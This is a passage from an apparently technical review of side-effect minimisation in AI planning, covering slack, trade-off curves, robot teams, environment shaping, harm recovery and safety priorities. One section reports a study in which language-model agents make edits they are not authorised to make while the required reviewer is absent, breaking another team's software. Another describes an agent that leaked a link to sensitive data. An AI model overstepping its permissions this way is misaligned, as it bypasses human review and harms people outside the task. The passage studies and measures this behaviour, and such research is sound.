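Drawing the curve requires computing a separate plan for each slack value. Miura and colleagues timed several planners at three slack settings each. On an open racetrack, one version of their method took about 26 seconds at every setting, while a plain linear program took between 6 and 15 minutes. On a group of search-and-rescue problems, their fastest version averaged 135 seconds at the smallest slack and 498 seconds at the largest. Computing ten points on the curve with their method would therefore take a little over 4 minutes for the racetrack and could take more than an hour for a search-and-rescue problem.

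The planner can avoid much of this work. It needs to find the best task value only once, because that value is the same for every slack. It can also find the corners of the convex curve with weighted sums, each of which is an ordinary planning problem:

1. Find the two ends, which are route A (loss 0, penalty 30) and route C (loss 6, penalty 0).
2. Choose the weight at which the ends tie. Here it is 0.2, because 0.2 × 30 = 6.
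3. Plan with that weight. A and C both score 26 and B scores 24, so the planner discovers B.
4. Repeat between A and B, and between B and C. The planner finds nothing better and stops.

The two ends and three weighted problems give the whole convex curve. The user never sees the weights. The shortcut misses some fixed routes, such as the version of B with a penalty of 28, which no weight would select.

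How a planner measures damage also affects how many tasks it can solve. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) looks for efficient plans that leave the world much as it was. It measures disruption by counting the facts that differ between the start and the end, such as where a truck is parked. Its exact method checks every fact after the plan has reached its goal. With half an hour per task, this method solved between 123 and 138 of 1,847 benchmark tasks, depending on the weight given to disruption, while a planner that ignored disruption solved 948. The approximate method solved up to 893. It adds a penalty for each change as it happens, even when the agent moves an object and later puts it back. Its plans were sometimes more disruptive than the most efficient plan.

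An hour of computing is not much for a delivery robot that repeats the same trips every day, but a robot that has to replan whenever somebody moves a chair would probably need a rougher curve with three or four points.

#### People may not be able to read it

Miura and colleagues warn that a very large set of policies may be hard to present. A long trip through many rooms could have thousands of useful policies, and adding a third objective turns the curve into a surface.

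With two objectives, the simplest approach is to show a few points on the curve and describe the damage at each. A few points help because most of the reduction in side effects tends to come from the first increases in slack, and the points at high slack differ little. With more objectives, the designer could combine all the side effects into one penalty, but would then again have to decide how bad a wet wall is compared with a scratched floor.

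A more practical difficulty is that every trip has its own curve, and hospital staff won't want to study 40 curves a day for a robot. They could instead look at curves for a few typical deliveries, choose a slack that works well on them, and check again when the layout changes. They would still be stating a slack in advance, but only after seeing how much it reduces side effects on typical deliveries.

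#### The agent must already know the side effects

The planner computes the curve from the penalties the agent has learned, so for a new robot that has had no feedback, the curve would be flat at zero. Even after feedback, a missed side effect distorts the curve, just as it distorts the computed slack. If the model wrongly treats route B as harmless, the curve reaches zero at a slack of 2, and the user chooses that slack.

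The curve gives some protection against false alarms. If the model wrongly assigns route C a penalty of 5, the slack algorithm returns 12, the loss on route D. The curve shows the user that raising the loss from 2 to 6 removes 5 points of penalty, and raising it from 6 to 12 removes another 5. Many users would refuse the longest detour, though some who would have taken on 4 more units of loss for a clean rug might now accept a dirty corner.

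Defenders of choosing from the curve can point out that a computed slack needs the same knowledge. Of the three methods, only a stated slack works from the first day, because it doesn't need that knowledge. A user could start with a cautious stated limit and switch to the curve once the agent has had enough feedback.

### What happened when researchers varied the slack

The most direct test is a 2022 study by Saisubramanian and colleagues. They ran their algorithm on problems with avoidable side effects, then gave the agent between 40% and 100% of the slack the algorithm returned. As in their 2020 conference paper, they used five small layouts for box pushing and five for driving. The agents had already learned the penalties from 7,000 queries to a simulated person or from 100 episodes of exploration. Each result averages 100 runs of the new policy.

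As the slack grew, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average task cost barely changed. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that the computed slacks are reasonable and affect the task only slightly. The small change in cost is unsurprising because the computed slacks were small. If the solver kept the whole trip within the slack, no policy in the test could cost much more than the fastest one.

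The experiment supports the claim that more slack means less damage, but it gives little information about diminishing returns. The tests included zero slack but otherwise started at 40% of the computed value. In the three-route example, that would be a slack of 2.4, and by then the robot has already left route A and the penalty has fallen by two-thirds. The untested range between zero and 40% may be where added slack reduces damage most.

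The penalty only tends to fall as slack grows, even though the ideal curve can never rise. One likely reason is that the agents planned with learned penalties, while the researchers measured the real ones. If an agent has not learned that a detour crosses a white carpet, extra slack can lead it to take that detour and do more damage.

#### Jumps and slopes

Miura and colleagues found sudden jumps under local slack and gradual changes under global slack, which look much like the staircase and the slope. They saw a similar contrast in a hybrid car that plans its route and decides when to run its engine. In the search-and-rescue problem, both planners found the policy with the lowest fuel use once they had enough slack.

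The kind of slack only partly explains the jumps. The local planner always takes the same action in a given state, while the global planner may randomise, so some of the jumps would probably remain under a global limit without randomisation.

An invented example shows how more slack on time can make the racing car worse at avoiding unsafe places. The car ranks its objectives in the order of the columns, has a slack of 2 on changes of velocity, and always drives the same way.

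| Drive | Time | Changes of velocity | Unsafe places entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| R | 23 | 6 | 5 |

With no slack on time, the car can choose between P and Q. The smoother one has 10 changes of velocity, so the limit is 12, and the car picks Q, which enters one unsafe place. A slack of 3 on time makes R available and lowers the limit on changes of velocity to 8. This rules out Q, and the car now enters five unsafe places. The guarantee that more slack never hurts applies only to the objective directly below the task, so a designer who ranks two kinds of side effect separately could give the robot more time and get more of the second kind.

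These experiments are better evidence about planning than about side effects, because most of the objectives measure time, fuel, energy or smooth driving. Only the racetrack's unsafe places resemble a side effect.

#### Tasks with nothing to trade

Sometimes the curve is almost flat. Pozanco and colleagues used weights instead of slack, but their smallest weight made disruption little more than a tie-breaker and their largest made it the main objective, so the resulting plans lie near the two ends of the curve. Under the exact method, about 10% of plans were less disruptive than plans chosen for cost alone with the smallest weight, and 37% with the largest. For the other 63%, the plan chosen for cost alone already changed as little as possible, so no amount of slack would have helped. The tasks were small and came from general planning benchmarks that weren't designed to have side effects.

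One task, scheduling satellite observations, did have a clear trade-off. One plan with the minimum cost of 9 made 8 changes, but others with the same cost made fewer. The least disruptive plan of all made 3 changes at a cost of 12. A user would accept the reduction that added no cost, then have to decide whether getting down to 3 changes was worth a third more cost.

### Slack in teams of robots

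With several robots, the slack on the horizontal axis can differ greatly from the actual loss in task performance. Choudhury and colleagues varied the slack for six box-pushing robots, whose side effect is noise, and for five painting robots, which block a corridor when more than one enters it. Each box-pushing robot had its own 5 × 5 area. The results are averages over five random layouts, with five rounds of planning for each.

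In box pushing, both the side effects and the task value tended to fall as the slack rose. Robots that coordinated with their neighbours removed about 60% of the side effects, while robots that learned separately removed about 50% and gave up more task performance. The average task value never fell below 90% of the original. Among the painting robots, coordination tended to do better than separate learning only when the slack exceeded 40% of the task value, though the robots actually gave up less than 5%.

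The gap comes from the local limit, which Choudhury and colleagues describe as conservative. A user who saw side effects plotted against the stated slack might think clearer corridors required a 40% loss. Plotting them against the robots' actual loss would avoid this mistake.

An average can also hide which robots give up more performance. In a team of four that learned separately, one robot used 21.6% of its slack and another used 0.5%. Coordination narrowed the range to 0.5–7.1%. If each robot works for a different person, each person may want to see their own robot's loss as well as the team's curve.

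Robots can sometimes reduce side effects a great deal with no slack at all. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, keep every robot's task performance optimal and estimate how much each robot contributes to the joint damage. They varied the share of robots that change their policies, from 10% to 100% of a team of 25, not the slack. Changing only some of the policies reduced side effects considerably, but some could remain even when every robot changed. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful situations fell from about 40% to 10%. All of these gains come at zero slack, the left-hand end of the curve, where the robots choose among equally good ways to do their tasks.

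### A penalty for harmful favours among language-model agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tests a related trade-off in AI agents built on language models. Two agents share a software repository and have separate tasks. One needs a change to a file that only the other may edit, and the reviewer who should approve the change is unavailable. The second agent often makes the edit anyway, and this favour can break software that belongs to an absent team.

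In the test relevant to slack, the obvious edit was harmful in every task, and a more careful edit would have worked just as well. An OpenAI model played both agents, in 20 runs of ten tasks for each condition. The researchers then added a penalty. An agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed, and both lost 10 points for every test that failed for the absent team.

The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks in which the agents did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Multiplying these shares gives a fall in harmful favours from about 34% of tasks to 17%. The success rate of the agents that needed help also fell by seven points.

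Choudhury and colleagues set a penalty but didn't limit how much success the agents could give up to avoid it. They also tested only one size of penalty, which isn't enough to draw a curve. To test a slack, they would have had to cap the drop in success at, say, five points and then measure how far harm could fall.

In another experiment, the agents faced no penalty but learned after each task which edit had broken the other team's tests. Harmful favours fell to 20.7% of all favours, and the agents did favours in 87% of tasks. The agents that needed help succeeded in 83.5% of tasks, more often than before. Because every task had a harmless solution, the agents could reduce the damage without giving up task performance once they knew what to avoid.

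## When no slack is enough

Slack reduces damage only if the task has a less harmful solution, the agent can recognise it, and the user will accept the performance it gives up. If any of these conditions fails, adding slack either doesn't help or gives up more performance than the user will accept. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent should do the task anyway, stop, or get help.

### Why slack fails

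Suppose a rug covers the whole floor between the box and its destination, so no policy completes the task without harm. The slack algorithm disables all harmful actions, which here include every push, so the box can no longer reach its goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues start the slack at infinity and replace that value only if the task still has a solution, so in this case the algorithm returns infinity.

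An infinite result means that no delay would make the delivery clean. It doesn't measure how much damage remains. The result is also infinite if a strip of rug one tile deep crosses the only doorway, although the robot then dirties one tile instead of twenty.

In other layouts a route without side effects exists, but nobody would accept the delay, as when a chair blocked route C and raised the computed slack from 6 to 100. The result then depends on whether the planner minimises side effects or forbids them. Srivastava and colleagues forbade them in a box-pushing test by capping their expected frequency at zero. Their planner found no solution with a slack of 15% of the best value, but with 20% it found a policy that caused no side effects in 10,000 simulated trips. A planner that minimises side effects would have returned a plan even at 15%, but that plan would have caused some.

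Slack also fails when the agent cannot represent what causes the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a box-pushing robot that predicted side effects only from whether it was pushing the box, not from the surface underneath. A person's feedback then seems contradictory, because they object to a push on the rug but approve a push on bare floor that looks identical to the robot. The robot can at best predict the same average penalty for every push.

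Suppose that average is 2.5, and that the three routes from the earlier example take 20, 22 and 26 pushes.

| Route | Pushes | Predicted penalty | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 22 | 55 | 10 |
| C | 26 | 65 | 0 |

The robot chooses A however much slack it has, because the shortest route has the fewest pushes. It would use extra slack only to push less, which does not help it avoid the rug.

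The missing information may also be about the past. When harm depends on how much of the rug the robot has already dirtied, it can't judge the harm from the current tile alone. Srivastava and colleagues add a memory called a finite-state controller, which moves between a few nodes during the trip, and the planner treats the current node as part of the state. They learned an eight-node controller for box pushing from 75 labelled trips and a seven-node controller for driving from 300. With these controllers, the agent avoided all harm at a slack of 15% in driving and 20% in box pushing.

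An older method based on the 2015 framework did harm on at least 94% of trips in both problems, at every slack from 15% to 25%. Its lack of memory was not the only cause, because the method failed about as often when single actions caused the harm and no memory was needed. It also used the strict local limit.

### When giving up is within the slack

Whether any slack is enough also depends on how the designer models failure. Without discounting, never delivering has an infinite cost, so even a slack of 1,000 on a 20-unit trip does not let the robot give up. It cannot skip even one trip in a million, because any chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. On a fully carpeted floor, it therefore always delivers, dirtying the rug each time.

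With discounting, the cost of never delivering is finite, which is why a slack of 7.17 let the robot abandon the earlier 20-move trip. For a trip of n one-unit moves, the slack that permits giving up is the cost of never finishing minus the cost of the trip:

γⁿ / (1 − γ)

The table gives the result for γ = 0.95, where never finishing costs 20.

| Moves to finish | Cost of finishing | Slack that permits giving up | As a share of the trip's cost |
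|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.03 | 11.97 | 149% |
| 30 | 15.71 | 4.29 | 27% |
| 60 | 19.08 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 100 | 19.88 | 0.12 | 0.6% |

Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a very high slack can let the agent leave its task undone to avoid side effects. On a long trip, this can happen even when the slack is not high. Because only pushing the box does damage, the robot can wander about without it and do no worse than if it stood still.

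Discounting can also make the algorithm return a finite slack when it should return infinity. On the carpeted floor with a 30-move trip, disabling every push leaves only policies that never deliver, each with a cost of 20. If the program accepts any finite value as a solution, it returns a slack of 4.29, and a robot with that slack abandons the delivery. The program therefore has to check that the robot can still reach the goal with the remaining actions.

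A fixed penalty for failure gives only partial protection. Suppose the designer plans without discounting and sets a penalty of 1,000 for a missed delivery. Skipping a 20-unit trip then adds 980 to the cost, so a slack of 3 lets the robot skip about one trip in 327. If every delivery does damage, the robot might use its slack to skip trips. A higher penalty makes skipped trips rarer, but only an infinite penalty or a separate rule that the robot must finish eliminates them.

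### Finishing with as little damage as possible

If the robot must finish, it can still choose the least harmful way to do it. For example, part of the carpet may already be worn, or one route may cross fewer tiles than another. The trade-off curve still falls as slack grows, but it levels off above zero.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this approach, with their 15% slack, on box-pushing layouts with no route to the goal over clean floor. Four ways of learning about the damage worked about as well as they had when the harm was avoidable: exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, lenient approval, corrections and exploration. Exploration matched the exact penalties. Strict approval did worse because it does not distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

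Suppose one route crosses three tiles of good rug, with a penalty of 10 each, and another crosses four tiles of worn rug, with a penalty of 5 each. Both routes are within the slack. In the study, the agent assigned the largest penalty in the problem, which would be 10 here, to every action the person rejected.

| Feedback | Learned penalty, good rug | Learned penalty, worn rug | Robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
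| Exact penalties | 30 | 20 | Worn |
| Strict approval | 30 | 40 | Good |
| Lenient approval | 30 | 0 | Worn |

Strict approval works well when a clean route exists, because the robot only has to identify what to avoid. If every route does damage, it has to rank the damage by how bad it is. Lenient approval happens to give the right answer here, but it would also send the robot over ten worn tiles, with a penalty of 50, to avoid three good ones.

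Corrections avoid part of this problem. If every action in a state does harm, the person chooses the least harmful one, and the robot records it as acceptable. Demonstrations had been unreliable in layouts with avoidable harm, but they matched the other techniques where harm was unavoidable, possibly because a demonstration on a carpeted floor also shows which damage is less severe.

Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude from these tests that their method can effectively reduce unavoidable side effects, but they also list such effects as a limitation, because a new policy may not reduce them much. Both conclusions can be true, since a robot may learn to do almost as little damage as possible and still leave a dirty carpet.

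The argument for finishing is that the damage is mild and the user wants the task done. A hospital that uses a robot to deliver medicine would presumably rather clean a floor than go without the medicine. Saisubramanian and colleagues object to methods that stop when harm is unavoidable, because such methods are no use to someone who expects the agent to finish and limit the damage. This argument is strongest when the user knows about the damage and has accepted it.

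### Stopping, or asking for permission

A user who sends a robot across the building may not know that every route crosses a rug. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) argues that the robot should not decide for the user whether to cross it. The robot changes only what it knows it may change and asks the user about the rest. It stops asking when it has found an acceptable plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it does not act and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely.

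Staying put would satisfy every prohibition, so Zhang and colleagues make reaching the goal a separate requirement. In their tests the robot earns 1 for turning off a switch and nothing otherwise, so doing nothing has a value of zero, not an infinite penalty. With the requirement in place, the robot cannot count inaction as a safe way of doing the task and has to report that it failed.

The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both cross the hall carpet, then one crosses the study rug and the other the bedroom rug. The robot thinks the user will allow a dirty hall carpet with probability 0.5 and each dirty rug with probability 0.6. If it asks about the hall first, a refusal rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with a rug because permission is more likely, it needs 2.24.

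Zhang and colleagues choose questions by tracking progress towards showing either that an acceptable plan exists or that none does. None exists if every useful route contains something the user has forbidden. To check whether one does, the robot lists the smallest sets of objects that would block every route if the user forbade them. Here those sets are the hall carpet alone and the two rugs together. Once the user has allowed at least one object in each set, some route is open. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, their two methods for choosing questions came close to the lowest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds each time.

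The 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues suits a robot that already has an acceptable but inefficient plan. In 1,500 simulated rooms, its advantage over simpler ways of choosing which objects to ask about was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets.

Once the user allows a dirty rug, though, the robot treats the rug as free to change and ignores how dirty it gets. If a chair blocks route C and the user says yes, the robot takes route A, which has a penalty of 30, even though route B has a penalty of 10 and is only two units worse at the task. The robot would do better to ask whether it may dirty the rug at all and then use a slack to limit the damage.

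Questions also take up the user's time, and there may be nobody available to answer them. A delivery robot that stops at night because it cannot ask about a doormat protects the doormat but fails to make the delivery. For mild harm, a sensible compromise might be to ask once, remember the answer, and finish the task if no answer comes.

### Changing the surroundings

A person can often prevent harm that the robot cannot avoid. For example, laying a protective sheet over the carpet makes the fastest route harmless, and the robot does not have to learn anything about carpets. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. They call the robot the actor and the person who changes the environment the designer, who is typically the user, not the engineer who built the robot.

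Their method uses one threshold for each of them. The actor's slack, δ_A, limits how much worse the robot may do its task after a change to the room:

V\*(E₀) − V(π, E) ≤ δ_A

Here E₀ is the original room, E is the changed one, and π is the robot's new policy. The comparison is always with the original room, so a series of changes cannot gradually make the task slower than the slack allows. The designer's tolerance, δ_D, is how much remaining harm the person will accept, measured in units of the side-effect penalty, not time.

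The algorithm works as follows.

1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the designer some sample trips.
2. The designer works out the robot's policy from these trips and estimates the harm. If it is at most δ_D, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change with the largest utility, which is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change. If no change is worth its cost, the process ends.
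4. The designer tries the change on the original room, and the robot plans again. If the robot cannot finish within δ_A, the designer discards the change.
5. The designer and the robot repeat steps 2 to 4 until the harm is tolerable or they have tried every change. The designer keeps the arrangement with the least harm.

If a carpet covers all 225 cells of a 15 × 15 grid and a trip pushes the box over 20 of them, the trip does 100 points of damage, because the box-pushing tests penalize each push over a rug by 5 points. The designer can cover the carpet with a sheet, which deducts 0.2 points per cell (45 in total), or remove it, which deducts 0.4 per cell (90 in total). Subtracting these deductions from the damage prevented gives the sheet a utility of 55 and removal a utility of 10, so the designer lays the sheet. A trip with only five pushes over the carpet does 25 points of damage, so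 neither change is worth making for a single trip. Over ten such trips, however, the sheet's deduction is 4.5 points per trip, which is less than the damage it prevents.

The sheet does not affect the robot's speed, so the robot keeps its policy and needs no slack. Blocking off part of the room, however, may force a detour that exceeds δ_A. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that the algorithm never increases the harm and that the robot can still finish within its slack. They cannot guarantee that the harm falls to δ_D, because there may be no effective change, or the damage prevented may not justify making one.

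#### What the tests found

In the box-pushing tests, the actor's slack and the designer's tolerance were both zero, and the designer had 24 possible changes to choose from. After seeing at most five sample trips, the designer found a change that removed all the side effects without altering the robot's policy. The methods' relative performance was similar whether or not the robot could have avoided the harm by itself. Where the harm was avoidable, the designer tried up to six changes, but a version limited to three worked about as well.

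Shaping did much better than having a person approve or reject the robot's actions, but the test conditions favoured shaping. The robot had zero slack, so it could not take a longer route, and its state did not include the rug. The test therefore shows that shaping can work where slack fails, but not that it works better than giving a well-informed robot enough slack.

The driving tests used a slack of 25%. When the designer could consider every change, shaping removed all side effects after ten sample trips. With only four changes to consider, it only reduced them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein then varied the number of cars from 10 to 300, each with its own slack. Shaping substantially reduced the total harm as the number of cars grew. With few cars, giving feedback to each one sometimes worked as well, but someone would have had to supervise every car.

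With many cars, the designer adds up the reductions in harm for all of them and subtracts the cost of the change once, so a repair that isn't worthwhile for one car can be worthwhile for a busy road. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest lowering the speed limit on quiet roads and filling the potholes on busy ones. In their tests, lowering the limit costs 0.5 per pothole and filling one costs 2. If both prevent the same harm, lowering the limit has the higher utility however busy the road is. Filling potholes is better only if driving slowly would exceed the cars' slack.

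#### Whether people would do it

In the survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, about 74% of respondents said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it, or about 48% of all respondents. About 93% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits a car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it, or about 57% of all respondents. These are stated intentions. The sensor also changes the car's behaviour more than its surroundings, so a passenger would still lose some time.

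With shaping, one change may prevent damage on every later trip, even if the robot never learns what it was doing wrong. But the designer has to express the cost of the work and the harm in the same units, which again requires the kind of exchange rate that slack avoids. The designer also needs control over the place, so a hospital can cover its own carpets but a taxi passenger can't fill a pothole. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes may also cause new side effects when the robot does other tasks, or get in the way of other machines.

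### Repairing the damage afterwards

Some harm is acceptable if somebody repairs it. In the 2018 work by Zhang and colleagues, the user may allow the robot to open a door as long as it closes the door before the task ends. Closing it takes one extra step, so one unit of slack would cover the repair. If the robot cleans a rug after delivering the box, the cleaning may use no slack because the task is already over, but it delays the next delivery. Saisubramanian and colleagues assumed in their 2022 box-pushing and driving tests that the agent could not undo the harm.

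*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies harm recovery by AI agents that operate a computer. It defines harm recovery as getting from a harmful state back to a safe one in the way people would prefer. In one task, an agent has posted a link to sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, and posts the link in the right channel with an explanation.

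Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans to find out what people value in a repair. People tended to favour quick, well-targeted repairs over thorough or long-term ones. Speed mattered more in urban routing, while communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support. Agreement between people who judged the same pair was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a single standard of good repair would disappoint many users.

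Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 50 recovery tasks, with a limit of either 15 or 50 steps. Their system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes ten recovery plans and chooses one with a small model trained on the human comparisons. On a chess-style rating scale, it scored 120 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which means people preferred its repairs about 67% of the time. A version that chose plans using written criteria scored 75 points above Claude alone and was preferred about 61% of the time. The benefit was clearest with the 15-step limit, where a poor choice of plan leaves fewer steps to recover. The scores reflect which repair people preferred and don't measure how much of the damage each one undid.

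The case for repair is that prevention sometimes fails, and an agent that has caused damage may be well placed to fix it quickly. But the agent first has to notice the damage, and Li and colleagues assume that a separate detector does this. They also acknowledge that some harm is irreversible, and that the prospect of repair could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. They present recovery as an addition to prevention, not a substitute.

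### When the task should yield

Methods that finish the task regardless of side effects depend on the harm being mild, which is why Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude safety-critical effects from theirs. They write that the order of priorities may have to change for such effects, because people will expect the agent to put safety ahead of its task.

A penalty cannot stop a robot that must finish its task. Suppose every route to a hospital ward carries some risk of knocking a patient over. A nurse would want the robot to wait, but it takes the route with the lowest expected penalty, whether an injury has a penalty of 10 or 10 million. A larger penalty can change only which route the robot takes.

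Simply reversing the order creates the opposite problem. If avoiding injury has strict priority, a robot with a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting somebody during a delivery never leaves its dock. The designer has to set an acceptable level of risk, which is in effect a slack on safety. The robot may then deliver if some route's risk is below that level, and must otherwise stop and call for help. Mild side effects can still rank below the task, with their own slack.

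When the potential harm is grave, the agent also needs to know about the danger before deployment. It may be acceptable for an agent to learn to avoid rugs by dirtying one, but not to learn to avoid patients by injuring one. Schimpf and Fluri make a similar argument about highly capable AI in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. They want guarantees before such a system first acts in the real world, because a catastrophic first mistake may leave no chance to correct the method.

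Schimpf and Fluri support this with reasoning, not experiments. They also warn that a system that avoids every high-impact effect could not intervene strongly when necessary, for example to protect people from another AI system. A system should therefore give up the task to avoid grave harm, but not to avoid every large change in the world.
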